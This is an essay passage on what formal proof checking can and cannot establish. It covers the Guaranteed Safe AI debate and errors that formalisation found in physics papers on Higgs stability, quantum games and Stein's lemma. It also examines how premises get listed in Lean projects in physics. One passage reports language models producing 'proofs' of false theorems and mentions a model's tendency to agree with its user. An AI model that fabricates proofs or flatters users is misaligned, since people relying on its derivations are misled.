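Andrew Dickson applied these objections to AI safety in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong. His targets included Guaranteed Safe AI, the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues that developers should have to certify an AI system against a model of the world. Dickson argued, much as Fetzer had, that proofs are about systems of symbols. In his view, physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a prover could derive what an AI system will do to people or cells, and even with such rules it would be very hard to collect good enough data on the starting conditions. He expected, at most, guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour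 over short periods. He also argued that a guarantee about a physical device would require repeated inspections of it.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already conceded part of this. Their bound for errors in the world model weakens with every step, which fits Dickson's remark about short periods. So both sides accept that the guarantee is conditional, but they disagree about whether anyone can build a good enough world model for the dangers that matter most, and neither side can settle that by argument.

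Dickson's point about inspections is harder to answer from the proposal, especially where rival states are supposed to check each other's certificates. A state can rerun a proof on its own computers, but that doesn't show whether its rival is running the certified system. Arms-control treaties face the same problem, and states have dealt with it by sending inspectors.

### Three claims that need different evidence

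People who say that "the difficulty moves into the premises" may mean that most of the doubt was in the premises to begin with, that formalisation adds a new doubt about the translation into formal language, or that a certificate makes readers trust the premises more than they should. Each of these could be true without the others.

Checking a derivation helps much more when the derivation is the main source of doubt than when the premises are. Suppose an argument's premises are true with probability p, its derivation is correct with probability q, and the two are independent. The argument is then sound with probability pq, and a perfect check of the derivation raises this to p. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.95, the check raises the probability from 57% to 60%, which is hardly worth the effort. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.6, the check raises it from 57% to 95%.

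*Most of the doubt was in the premises.* This claim means that p is usually well below q. Thule is one example, and Maurer's remark about specifications is testimony from someone who knew the field. A large collection of wrong arguments, sorted by whether the fault lay in the derivation or in a premise, would be better evidence. It would still miss undiscovered mistakes, which may be more common in long derivations or in premises that are hard to test. The claim may also hold in some fields and not in others.

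Translating an argument into a formal language can introduce errors. Joshua Turner made this point about programs in one of the 1979 letters. Before a machine can compare a program with its specification, somebody has to encode the specification, and the encoding is open to the same mistakes as the program. Let t be the probability that the formal statement is a faithful translation, again independent of the rest. A reader who relies on the formal version alone then has a sound argument with probability pt, so the certificate is an improvement only if t is greater than q. With p at 0.6, q at 0.95 and t at 0.9, the probability of having a sound argument falls from 57% to 54%. A reader who also keeps the paper argument loses nothing, because a bad translation doesn't change the original. To estimate t, people who understand the original arguments would have to compare them with the formal statements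 and count the mismatches.

*Readers trust the premises too much.* An experiment could test this psychological claim by giving two groups of readers the same argument with the same false premise, telling only one group that a proof assistant has checked the derivation, and comparing how often each group notices the falsehood. De Millo and colleagues offered an anecdote instead. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected people to verify every Euclid program. De Millo and colleagues compared this to the *Titanic*. The designers did omit a safeguard because they expected a proof, but this doesn't show that they examined their specifications any less carefully.

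## How often the derivation is the part that is wrong

Checking published derivations helps readers little if nearly all of them are correct. Nobody seems to have checked a large sample of physics derivations to find out how often they are wrong. But people formalising well-known physics papers have found mistakes in two of them, each about twenty years after publication. In a third case, readers found a gap in a proof before anyone formalised the result.

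### A stability theorem that failed at the boundary

The Standard Model of particle physics contains one Higgs doublet, a pair of complex fields involved in giving other particles their mass. The two-Higgs-doublet model adds a second. A formula called the potential gives an energy for every combination of field values, and the potential is stable if that energy has a lower limit. Without a lower limit, the model has no state of lowest energy. The most general potential has 14 adjustable parameters, so it is not obvious whether a given choice of them makes the potential stable.

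In 2006, Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues, in *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, gave a method for deciding this, and their paper became a standard reference. They wrote the energy as

V = K0 · J2(k) + K0² · J4(k).

K0 is never negative and measures the overall size of the two fields. The vector k has three components and a length of at most 1, and describes how the fields relate to each other. One can think of each k as a direction in which the fields can grow. J2 and J4 are functions of k whose form depends on the parameters.

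Suppose you fix a direction and let the fields grow. If J4 is positive, the K0² term eventually dominates, so the energy has a floor. If J4 is zero, there is a floor as long as J2 is not negative. If J4 is negative, there is no floor. So every direction has a floor exactly when the following is true, which Tooby-Smith calls condition C:

- for every k, either J4(k) > 0, or J4(k) = 0 and J2(k) ≥ 0.

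Maniatis and colleagues took condition C to be equivalent to stability, and their Theorem 1 was a reworking of that claim. But stability requires a single floor that holds for all directions. There are infinitely many directions, so each can have its own floor while the floors get lower without limit, just as every whole number is finite although there is no largest one.

Tooby-Smith found the mistake while adding standard results about the model to Physlib. He had chosen the 2006 paper because its mathematical style would make it easy to formalise and he thought it unlikely to contain an error. He then constructed a potential that satisfies condition C but is unstable, and proved both facts in Lean. For this potential, J2 = k2 and J4 = (1 − k1)². J4 is never negative, and it is zero only if k1 = 1. In that case k2 = 0, because k has length at most 1, and so J2 = 0. Condition C therefore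 holds.

In the direction k1 = cos θ, k2 = −sin θ, k3 = 0, the lowest energy falls as the angle θ shrinks toward zero. In any direction where J4 is positive and J2 is negative, the lowest energy is −J2²/(4·J4). For small θ, J2 is about −θ and J4 is about θ⁴/4, so the lowest energy is about −1/θ².

| θ | J2 | J4 | K0 where the energy is lowest | Lowest energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.84 | 0.21 | 2 | −0.84 |
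| 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.000025 | 2,000 | −100 |
| 0.01 | −0.010 | 0.0000000025 | 2,000,000 | −10,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |

At θ = 0 the energy is zero however large the fields are, so checking only that direction would not reveal the problem, which appears in directions close to it. Tooby-Smith thinks many readers would assume that this potential is stable, because its quartic part is never negative and its quadratic part vanishes whenever the quartic part does.

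Tooby-Smith did not formalise the step from condition C to Theorem 1, because he thought the connection was easy to see from the 2006 paper. His Lean proof therefore shows only that condition C is not sufficient for stability, and a reader needs the paper to conclude that Theorem 1 is false. The original team agreed with him. The journal received their *Correction* (2026) on 16 April, five days before the date on his paper, and published it online on 6 July.

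In their corrected text, Maniatis and colleagues thank Tooby-Smith for pointing out the missing condition. They now require a single constant C for which J2² ≤ C · J4 in every direction where J4 is positive and J2 is negative. The counterexample fails this test because J2²/J4 is about 4/θ², and no constant is large enough for every θ. Theorem 1 no longer decides what they call the marginal case, where J4 and J2 are both zero in some direction and condition C holds. Readers must now check that case against the new condition. Tooby-Smith had already proved an equivalent condition in Lean.

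Tooby-Smith expects little effect on later results. Many physicists look only at the quartic part when they discuss stability, and the error affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable. That boundary is narrow. If you add 0.001 to J4 in every direction in the counterexample, the energy can never fall below −250. Symmetries can still put a model close to the boundary. Maniatis and colleagues discuss a supersymmetric model for which they need to allow J4 to be zero, but they require J2 to be positive there, and the error doesn't affect that case.

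This was an error in the derivation. The fields, the potential and the definition of stability were as physicists intended, but the conclusion did not follow from them.

### An earlier error in quantum game theory

Tooby-Smith believed this was the first non-trivial error anyone had found in a physics paper through formalisation, but someone appears to have found one more than six years earlier.

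In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each. *Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies* (Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein, 1999), a letter in a leading physics journal, proposed a version in which each player acts on one of two entangled particles, and a measurement then decides the payoffs. Two angles, θ and φ, describe a move. Moves with φ = 0 count as classical. Among these, θ = 0 means cooperating, θ = π means defecting, and other values are intermediate.

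The letter reported that a certain pair of quantum moves gives both players the reward of 3 and is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by switching alone. It also reported that a player with access to quantum moves can guarantee at least 3 against any classical opponent by using a "miracle move".

The second result is false. Bordg and He (2019), in *Comment on “Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies”*, showed that when the particles are maximally entangled, the miracle move gives a payoff of 3 − 2 sin θ, where θ is the opponent's angle. The payoff is 3 if the opponent cooperates or defects, but only 1 at θ = π/2. The opponent also gets 1 there, so both players do as badly as if they had both defected. A 2002 introduction to the field had repeated the original claim and got the sign wrong, giving the payoff as 3 + 2 sin θ, which never falls below 3 and so seemed to prove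 the claim.

Bordg, Lachnitt and He found the mistake while building a library of formalised quantum theory (*Certified Quantum Computation in Isabelle/HOL*, 2020). They report that nobody in the field had noticed it before. Eisert and his co-authors acknowledged the error and found a fix that restored their conclusions about the miracle move, and the journal published an erratum.

Lawrence Paulson, from Bordg's department, reported the case to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, where people had been discussing whether formalisation ever uncovers significant errors. One participant recalled that in 2014 there seemed to be no examples. In *Errors discovered as a result of formalization*, Paulson (2020) argued that the error must count as significant because nearly a thousand papers had cited the letter.

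The error in the letter seems to count against Tooby-Smith's claim. It may have been easier to repair than the one he found, but it is hard to call trivial, because the false claim was one of the letter's two announced results. And although one could argue that the letter is really about game theory, physicists wrote it for a physics journal.

The letter's other result also had a flaw, which was found without a proof assistant. The result depended on restricting the players to moves that two angles can describe, a restriction the letter asserted was harmless. Benjamin and Hayden's *Comment on “Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies”* (2001) showed that if players may use every move quantum mechanics allows, the announced pair is no longer an equilibrium, and neither is any other pair of deterministic quantum moves.

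Bordg, Lachnitt and He knew about this problem and noted that the restriction probably doesn't correspond to any reasonable physical constraint. They formalised the restricted game anyway, with the limits on the angles as hypotheses, and Isabelle accepted their proof that the pair is an equilibrium. The letter had made the restriction part of the derivation by saying that it "proves to be sufficient", but in Isabelle it became a premise. Whether a mistake counts as one in the derivation or in the premises therefore depends partly on how people write the argument down.

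### A gap that readers found first

Suppose a laboratory receives many copies of a quantum state and tests whether it is the state ρ or some alternative. The test can wrongly reject ρ or wrongly accept it. Under the quantum Stein's lemma, if the acceptable chance of wrongly rejecting ρ is fixed, the chance of wrongly accepting it can be made to fall exponentially with the number of copies. The rate is the relative entropy, a measure of how easily the two states can be told apart. The generalised lemma allows the alternative to be any state in a large set, such as the set of all unentangled states, and the copies need not be independent.

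A proof of the generalised lemma appeared in 2010, and in 2023 researchers found a gap in it. *Lean-Quantum* (2026), a paper on a library of formalised quantum information, reports two later proofs, one of the lemma under its original assumptions and one of a stronger version under weaker assumptions. The 2010 derivation was therefore incomplete, but its conclusion was true.

Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025), in *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*, then formalised one of the new proofs, which Hayashi and Yamasaki had published in 2024. They found only minor imprecisions. At one point the 2024 proof subtracts one relative entropy from another, although relative entropy can be infinite and infinity minus infinity is undefined. Lean did not permit the step, so the team used only sums instead. Elsewhere the proof starts from any sequence of states and repeatedly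 shrinks the gap between two quantities. This fails if the gap is infinite at the start, but a sequence with a finite gap was easy to find. In October 2025 the Lean proof still assumed a short list of standard facts, so it did not yet check the whole argument.

Meiburg and colleagues could easily have missed the subtraction problem. Lean users often give an undefined or infinite quantity an arbitrary value, usually zero, to simplify proofs. Meiburg and colleagues considered defining relative entropy this way but kept the infinite values, and they say they could not have caught the problem with the simpler definition. Formalising a paper therefore doesn't guarantee finding every slip in it, even when the formal proof is correct.

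### What error rate these cases support

Tooby-Smith writes that his was one of the first research-level physics papers anyone had tried to formalise, and that one could make a "worrying extrapolation" from it. He does not say how many others there were. If five had been tried and one had failed, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 72% (the usual 95% interval).

| Papers attempted | Papers with an error | 95% interval for the true error rate |
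|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.5% to 72% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.1% to 25% |
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 11% |

The first row fits almost any view about the value of checking. If an argument's premises are 60% likely to be true, a perfect check of the derivation adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance that the argument is sound when 0.5% of derivations are wrong, and 43 points when 72% are wrong. The last row shows what a deliberate study of 100 papers might achieve, but only if the researchers picked the papers at random and reported all the results.

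The existing cases are not a random sample, and the selection could bias the rate in either direction. Tooby-Smith chose a paper that he expected to be right and that physicists had used for twenty years, so an obscure paper might be more likely to contain an error. But he wrote a paper about this case because it failed. If the formalisation had succeeded, the results would have gone into Physlib and few people outside the project would have heard about them. Estimating the rate just after the first failure also makes it look higher than it would with a stopping point chosen in advance.

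Stein's lemma is unrepresentative for another reason. Meiburg and colleagues chose it partly because the original proof had a gap, and they formalised a later proof that came out of an effort to fill that gap. The people who wrote it therefore had good reason to be careful. All three cases are also unusually mathematical. A typical physics paper relies on approximations and appeals to intuition that nobody has yet formalised, and these cases provide little evidence of how often those go wrong.

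The rate also depends on what counts as an error. A strict reader could count all three original papers as failures, because each contained a step that did not work. But the errors mattered much less to someone who wanted to use the results. The generalised Stein's lemma was true, the miracle move could be repaired, and the stability theorem gave wrong answers only on a boundary. Such a reader needs the conclusion to hold in the case at hand, and in this small sample that was more likely than every step being correct.

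None of this is much evidence about derivations that AI systems write. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which researchers asked language models to prove false theorems. The best model tested produced a "proof" about 29% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a model that tends to agree with its user will make different mistakes from a physicist who wants to get a paper through peer review. The case for checking AI-written derivations doesn't depend on how reliable physicists are.

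### Whether the errors needed a proof assistant

All of these mistakes are easy to explain once somebody has found them. To explain the mistake in the miracle move, you only need to put θ = π/2 into a formula. A physicist could have found it in 1999 by testing a few of the opponent's angles.

The stability error would have been harder to find by testing. The marginal case requires J4 and J2 to be exactly zero in the same direction. If you chose the 14 parameters at random you would almost never get such a potential, so random tests would have kept confirming condition C. A computer search would make you suspicious only if you already had Tooby-Smith's potential or one like it. For Tooby-Smith's, it would find a lowest energy of about −75 among fields with K0 up to 1,000, and about −7,500 with K0 up to a million, always at the edge of the search. A proof has to cover the marginal case too,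 which is an advantage of trying to write one in full.

Even here, Tooby-Smith had to find the counterexample himself. A proof assistant can reject a faulty step, but it usually can't show whether the claim is false or the right proof just hasn't been found. A careful reader could have asked the same question about the floors without using Lean, just as readers found the gap in the 2010 proof of Stein's lemma without it. In the other two cases, formalisation helped because it required somebody to justify every step of an argument that most people were content to cite.

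A language model could perhaps do that job with less effort. Koren compared three ways of checking economic theory written by a language model, none of which used a proof assistant. The test problem came from a model of university grades in which performance depends on the student's ability and the course's difficulty, so an able student in a hard course can get a worse grade than a weaker student in an easy one. A university can correct for this by comparing students and courses through the enrolments that connect them, but then each enrolment affects how accurately the university can estimate everyone's ability. Koren asked for a system of payments that would make people take that effect into account.

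In the first approach, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a proof under strict instructions to leave no gaps and to separate what it had proved from what it had guessed. Nothing else checked the result. In the second, OpenAI's Codex tried to refute Claude's claims, while Koren judged the objections and ran simulations. In the third, a larger project, separate agents handled literature, proofs and code, and a reviewer agent had to approve each part.

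Codex overturned three claims that Koren had initially believed:

- Claude's mechanism was supposed to leave people with no incentive to manipulate it however things turned out. A counterexample with two students who both take the same two courses showed that this holds only on average.
- The payments were supposed to add up to zero. Codex proved that they could not.
- Claude had claimed that one of its constructions was necessary, but the standard method already had the property in question.

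In the larger project, the reviewer rejected a scheme for rewarding instructors who grade honestly, because an instructor could do better by always reporting the same thing. It also found a counterexample to a claim that a solution exists and made the agents weaken the claim. Koren concluded that the single pass produced the most polished but least checked text.

Koren says that a substantial fraction of Codex's objections were false alarms, such as treating a standard convention as an error, and that a person has to check the algebra behind each objection. Checking the objections instead of the proof saves work only if there are few enough of them. Koren tried one problem, with one pair of models and one person judging the results. None of the three approaches produced exactly the mechanism the task asked for, and Koren warns that the mathematics in the paper remains unverified.

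The larger problem is that nobody knows which errors Codex missed. If it finds a counterexample, anyone can check it. If it finds nothing, the derivation may be correct or Codex may have overlooked a flaw. By contrast, a proof that passes Lean's kernel has no invalid step. To measure the miss rate, researchers could give models a mixture of sound papers and papers with known errors, including the original versions of the 1999 and 2006 papers. They would need models that had not seen the corrections, and would have to count false alarms as well as errors found.

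A critic can also object to assumptions that a kernel must accept. Benjamin and Hayden objected that the players in the quantum game should have had more moves. Isabelle could not have detected this problem, because the restricted game is consistent. A language model instructed to attack the whole argument might have identified the missing moves as a problem, although Koren's comparison didn't test models on such objections and left people to judge the economic significance of the results.

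## Whether the premises of a physics argument can be listed in full

Checking a derivation leaves people with less to judge only if they have a complete list of the premises that remain. In one sense Lean always provides this list, which consists of a theorem's hypotheses, definitions and axioms. But it covers only what the proof needs, and the original argument may have relied on more. Physics is a hard case because physicists accept many results that nobody has proved rigorously. Douglas writes that they trust such results because the reasoning is coherent, independent calculations agree and the predictions fit experiments.

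### Choosing where an argument begins

Physlib, the Lean library of physics, has no single set of axioms for the whole subject. A contributor can start from an established set of axioms or, as most physics papers do, from the equation that a particular calculation uses. Krippendorf and colleagues explain that the result is then conditional on that starting point, which somebody may later derive from a deeper theory. Tooby-Smith's *HepLean* (2024), which introduced one of Physlib's predecessors, describes storing the result of a calculation as the statement of a theorem and the calculation itself as the proof.

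The premises listed in a formal proof depend on which equation it starts from. For a pendulum of length L at angle θ from the vertical, Newton's laws give θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For small swings sin θ is close to θ, so textbooks use θ″ = −(g/L)θ and derive a period of 2π√(L/g). Someone who starts a Lean file from the second equation can prove that formula exactly, and the hypotheses won't include "the swing is small" because the proof doesn't need it. Yet a pendulum that swings 20° to each side takes 0.8% longer than the formula predicts, and one that swings 90° takes 18% longer.

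One could instead start from the first equation and prove that the period is within 1% of 2π√(L/g) for swings of up to 20°. That theorem is harder to prove, but it includes the limit on the swing as a hypothesis, where a user can see it. Krippendorf and colleagues expect formalisation to make physicists write down such limits. The pendulum example suggests that this happens only when the file starts from the equation as it was before the approximation.

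### Conditions that surface in a short derivation

Lean does bring some hidden conditions into the open. Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover*, formalised two standard theories of adsorption, the process by which gas molecules stick to a surface. In the simpler one, due to Irving Langmuir, each site on the surface holds at most one molecule. Write f for the fraction of sites that are occupied and P for the pressure. The argument is then:

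- Molecules land on empty sites at a rate aP(1 − f), where a is a constant.
- They leave occupied sites at a rate df, where d is another constant.
- At equilibrium the two rates are equal, so aP(1 − f) = df.
- Therefore f = KP/(1 + KP), where K = a/d.

The last step divides by d, so a Lean proof needs the hypothesis that d is not zero. The formula fails without it. If d is zero, molecules land and never leave, so the surface fills up and f is 1. But Lean's library sets any number divided by zero equal to zero, so K would be 0 and the formula would give an empty surface.

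In the other theory, known as BET, molecules can pile up in layers. Let x be the pressure as a fraction of the pressure at which the gas condenses, and let c measure how much more strongly the first layer binds than the others. Adding up the layers gives two infinite series, and the average number of layers comes out as

cx / ((1 − x)(1 + (c − 1)x)).

The series converge only if x is below 1, so x < 1 must also be a hypothesis. With c = 100 and x = 2, the formula gives about −1 layers. The condition makes physical sense because the gas turns into liquid at x = 1.

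The proof of the BET equation works for any x from 0 up to 1, but chemists usually fit the equation only for x between about 0.05 and 0.3, because real surfaces depart from its premises, such as the premise that all sites are alike. Lean can check the proof without the narrower range being stated.

The premises can also omit units. If K and P are plain real numbers, nothing stops someone from giving K per bar and P in pascals. With K at 1 per bar and a pressure of 1 bar, half the sites are full. If the same pressure is entered as 100,000 pascals, the formula gives 99.999%. Krippendorf and colleagues list automatic dimension checking among the tools that physics formalisation projects repeatedly need.

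### Eight postulates for a result nobody can prove

Douglas tried to list all the premises for a much harder case, the Seiberg–Witten solution. The solution concerns a hypothetical relative of the theory of the strong nuclear force, with extra symmetry that makes it easier to analyse. In 1994 Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten argued for an exact description of how this theory behaves at low energies. A proof would first require constructing the theory mathematically, which nobody has done. Douglas's draft paper of July 2026 covers the simplest version, called SU(2), in detail.

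The theory has many possible lowest-energy states, each labelled by a complex number u. In each of them, the low-energy physics resembles electromagnetism, and a complex number τ gives the strength of the force. Seiberg and Witten's claim is that one can read τ off the geometry of the curve

y² = (x² − u)² − Λ⁴,

where Λ sets the theory's energy scale. The right-hand side is zero at x = ±√(u + Λ²) and x = ±√(u − Λ²). Two of these four values coincide only if u is Λ² or −Λ², and at those two points a charged particle becomes massless.

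Douglas's physical premises are roughly these:

| Postulate | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| H0 | At low energies the theory reduces to one or more copies of electromagnetism, with a grid of possible electric and magnetic charges |
| H1 | A single well-behaved complex function determines τ, and the imaginary part of τ is positive |
| H2 | The low-energy description breaks down exactly where a charged particle becomes massless |
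| H3 | Moving u once around such a point relabels the charges, in a way that the massless particle determines |
| H4 | Which charges count as electric and which as magnetic is a matter of convention |
| H5 | A symmetry of the theory moves the values of u around and maps the points of breakdown onto each other |
| H6 | Where the force is weak, the solution matches the standard approximate calculation plus corrections of a known form |
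| H7 | Changing Λ rescales the theory, and certain rotations of Λ in the complex plane change nothing physical |

A low-energy description can leave out a heavy particle because there isn't enough energy to make one. The description fails if the particle's mass falls to zero, and H2 adds the stronger claim that it fails nowhere else. The positivity in H1 rules out states with negative probabilities. In empty space, the equations of ordinary electromagnetism keep their form if you swap the electric and magnetic fields and reverse the sign of one. H4 generalises this fact, so two formulas for τ that differ only by such a relabelling describe the same physics.

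The postulates are hypotheses in Douglas's theorems. He reserves Lean's axioms for classical mathematics that Lean's library doesn't yet contain. For SU(2) there are five such axioms: two facts about how one surface can cover another, two identities about theta functions, and Jacobi's inversion theorem. He has decided not to try to prove them because textbooks already contain proofs.

From these he proves that a suitable τ exists on some region of u, and that any other candidate agrees with it up to a relabelling of the charges. He also proves that there are exactly two points of breakdown, which Seiberg and Witten had assumed. Within a certain class of curves, the charge relabelling and the positivity of τ allow 2, 14, 26 and so on such points, and H7 excludes every number except 2. The formal version made clear what each premise contributes, which an informal argument can easily hide.

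Lean's axiom audit does not list the physical inputs behind each of Douglas's results, although he writes in his introduction that it does. He states those inputs as hypotheses and definitions, which the audit leaves out. For the SU(2) uniqueness theorem, the audit lists only Lean's three standard axioms and the two covering facts.

The unfinished extension to larger symmetry groups shows how misleading the audit could be. Its main theorems depend on a single extra axiom, which Douglas describes as purely mathematical. According to the Lean code in his appendix, one clause of that axiom states that any two candidates satisfying the bundled postulates are equivalent if the regions where they are defined overlap in one connected piece. This clause is also the uniqueness theorem, so the theorem just restates part of the axiom. Douglas's rule that mathematical axioms may not use physical vocabulary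 doesn't exclude the clause, because it refers to the postulates by a mathematical name. He calls the axiom a coarse package and leaves this part to future work. But the audit would print only the name `periodRigidityAxiom`, so a reader couldn't tell from it that the axiom includes the theorem.

### Mistakes in the postulates

Several of the postulates were wrong at first, and Douglas is frank about how:

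- The first version treated τ as an ordinary function of u, with one value at each point. Complex analysis then forces τ to be constant, which describes a theory without interactions. The real τ changes when u goes around a point of breakdown and comes back.
- H6 placed no restriction on the form of the corrections. You could take any formula at all, subtract the standard calculation and call the remainder a correction, so H6 excluded nothing. The repaired version specifies how the corrections scale.
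- H5 required a symmetry that returns u to its starting value after exactly four steps. The underlying field φ has one, which multiplies φ by i. But u behaves like φ², so each step multiplies u by −1 and two steps are enough. The intended SU(2) theory didn't satisfy the postulate.

Lean does not check whether a hypothesis excludes everything or nothing, so people had to find these mistakes. External review caught the first, and Douglas found the third when he tried to prove that the real theory satisfies H5. For every "there exists" in a hypothesis, he now asks what would stop someone from choosing the object afterwards to fit. People who write premises in other fields could use the same test.

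Douglas also ran 278 numerical checks, to 30 or 40 digits, in software that shares no code with the Lean files. They exposed two errors, both in the checking software. Such checks can confirm values but can't show whether a statement is the one you need. One set of proposed axioms passed 62 of them but was then rejected because an AI model instructed to attack it found three gaps, including missing limits at a boundary. In another case, a definition contained the wrong kind of matrix, but nothing failed because the matrix had every property that the proofs used.

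All this makes the list much better than a first draft, but it may still be wrong. The fault in H6 survived several earlier rounds of repair, and AI models, which may share blind spots, did much of the writing and reviewing. The best evidence for the physics is still that three independent ways of calculating the solution agree, which physicists knew before anyone formalised it.

The postulates also leave out how low the energy has to be for the description to hold. If u is close to Λ², one charged particle is very light, and the energy has to be too low to produce it. The Lean definitions don't include energy, so a user has to know this limit already.

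### A dictionary for a whole textbook

Douglas collects the definitions that match physical concepts to mathematical objects into what he calls a dictionary. In *AxQM*, Yin, Taylor and colleagues (2026) took the same approach to a standard textbook on quantum computation by Michael Nielsen and Isaac Chuang. The postulates of quantum mechanics are basic definitions in the paper's Lean library, and every formal statement is a dictionary entry for a claim in the book. Yin, Taylor and colleagues warn that the dictionary "is also where an error can enter".

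A textbook exercise might ask for a proof that a particle starting from rest with constant acceleration a travels a distance that grows with the square of the time. A Lean file could define "distance travelled" as at²/2 and then prove that the distance travelled equals at²/2. The file would compile and add no axioms, but it would skip the derivation that the exercise asks for. A faithful version would start with an unknown path x(t), assume that x″ = a and that x and x′ are both zero at the start, and derive the formula.

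Yin and colleagues think physics is more exposed to this mistake than mathematics, because physics texts use the same word for a thing and for the mathematical object that models it. One safeguard is to prove other properties the definition should have. Krippendorf and colleagues report that many physics projects require this before they accept a definition. Here you could prove that the second derivative of at²/2 is a, which would connect the formula to acceleration.

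The textbook is unusually mathematical for a physics book, but Yin and colleagues formalised only 505 of its 687 numbered items. They left out the other quarter or so: essay questions, intuitive arguments, graphs, numerical computations, research problems and anything that needs infinitely many dimensions.

The restriction to finite dimensions suits quantum computers, which have a finite number of quantum bits, but not a particle moving along a line. The particle's position q and momentum p must satisfy qp − pq = iħ, where ħ is a nonzero constant of nature. In n dimensions, q and p would be n × n matrices, and the right-hand side would be iħ times the identity matrix. The diagonal entries of qp − pq always add up to zero, but those of iħ times the identity add up to iħn. So no such matrices exist, and a theorem in this library that assumed them would be vacuous.

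Reuse gives some reason to trust the library's definitions. The typical item shares 84% of the definitions and results it depends on with other items. Yin and colleagues say that this limits errors but doesn't rule them out. All four work for, or helped found, the company Axiomatic AI. They keep their proofs private to prevent AI models from training on them, so outsiders can check only the statements.

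They also found a mistake in someone else's benchmark that shows how easily an approximation can lose its error bound. You can simulate a quantum system by breaking its evolution into m short steps, and the textbook claim is that the error is at most K/m for some fixed number K. The formal statement reversed the order, requiring only that some K exist for each m, so K could change with m. Any error would satisfy that. If the error stayed at 0.5 however many steps you took, you could choose K = m/2.

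Even the correct claim only describes what happens as m grows. An engineer who can run only 100 steps needs to know K, because if K is 1,000 the bound is 10, which is useless when the error can never exceed 2. Many results in physics that hold in some limit, such as an infinitely large sample, have the same limitation. Even if the theorem is true and its hypotheses are complete, the reader may not know how close a real system has to be to the limit.

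A short list of premises can also hide how much each one assumes. Yin and colleagues give the standard theory of superconductivity as an example. It assumes an effective attraction between electrons and considers only a simplified class of quantum states. The rest, including the temperature at which superconductivity sets in, then follows rigorously. But the attraction comes from a calculation that is not rigorous, and the simplification is only partly justified. Judging the second premise requires estimating how much the neglected states matter, which is most of the difficulty.

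### When physicists disagree about the definition

In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) formalised in Lean the construction of a four-dimensional free quantum field, one whose particles never interact. They proved that the field satisfies five conditions from a book by James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe. Their first release assumed three mathematical results as axioms. In later releases, they and other Lean users proved two of these and removed the need for the third, so the proof now relies only on Lean and its mathematics library.

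The team had more lasting trouble with definitions. Several turned out to be wrong, including early versions of the five conditions. The team had defined the correlation between the field's values at two points by an integral that physicists use routinely. That integral converges only because positive and negative parts cancel, and Lean's library assigns the value zero to such integrals, so the formula could have made the correlation zero. A mathematician who joined the project noticed the problem, and the team switched to an explicit formula.

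Peter Woit of Columbia University objected to the project as a whole in a blog post, *Formalization of QFT?*. He argued that one can't claim to have formalised quantum field theory, because physicists have no accepted definition of it. Glimm and Jaffe's conditions require a probability distribution over all possible configurations of the field. Woit wrote that this suits only the simplest kind of field and doesn't apply to the fields behind the forces and matter we observe. He also wrote that nobody had doubted the proof, and he feared that formalisation would keep physicists working on definitions that have been unproductive for decades.

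In the replies, Erhard Seiler, who published a monograph in the field in 1982, agreed that physics gives no reason to require a probability distribution and that the requirement excludes some theories of interest, but he didn't think matter particles were the main obstacle. Arnold Neumaier disputed Woit's claim that only free fields are possible in four or more dimensions, because the proofs rule out only one way of constructing other fields. A commenter called A.J. thought the authors deserved praise whichever definition was right, since one of the theorems they had to prove is used in much of mathematics. None of the authors replied under their own names.

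Woit's point that there is no settled definition has some support. Glimm and Jaffe's conditions are a variant of the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms, and *Stochastic quantization and Osterwalder-Schrader axioms for quantum field theory models* (2026) notes that the literature contains several versions of these axioms, which may not be equivalent. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues acknowledge that their version is more restrictive than the original. They chose it mainly because Lean's library covers probability fairly well and lacks much of what the alternatives need. That is sensible for a first project, but it means that their choice of premises depended partly on the state of the software.

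Woit's objection does not affect the theorem, because the paper's abstract claims a result only for a free field. But it is a reason not to treat the five conditions as a definition of the theories physicists use. Although the premises here are listed in full, including Lean's own axioms, experts still disagree about what they describe.

### From a symbol to a measurement

GIFT is a self-published project that claims to derive the measured constants of particle physics from geometry. Its documentation mentions no outside review. The project's *Formal Verification in Theoretical Physics* reports more than 290 relations checked in Lean, with "zero domain-specific assumptions".

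One of the relations concerns the Weinberg angle, which describes how the electromagnetic and weak forces mix. The Lean theorem is that 21/(77 + 14) = 3/13. The three whole numbers on the left enter as definitions, and Lean does the arithmetic, so the theorem needs no premise about physics. Only its name and the accompanying text connect 3/13 to the Weinberg angle, and GIFT's page acknowledges that the proof does not cover this connection. The page also cites a theorem for the existence of the geometric space and describes that theorem as "axiomatized", which is hard to reconcile with the claim of zero assumptions.

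The audits of GIFT's Weinberg angle theorem and Douglas's SU(2) uniqueness theorem contain no physics. But Douglas's theorem includes physical hypotheses in its statement, which he could test and find wrong, while GIFT's theorem includes none, so a physicist has nothing in it to test.

A physicist would have to look outside the file to assess the claim. GIFT compares 3/13, which is about 0.231, with the squared sine of the weak mixing angle. One common definition of that quantity gives about 0.231 and another about 0.223, so the agreement depends on which of them the theory is supposed to predict. The page also uses at least nine whole-number constants of this kind, and there are 252 ways to put three different ones into a fraction of the form a/(b + c). With that many choices, some fractions will probably fall close to a measured value by chance. The match would mean more if someone had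 fixed the formula before looking at the measurement, and a proof can't show whether they did.

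## What proofs about auctions and markets leave to be believed

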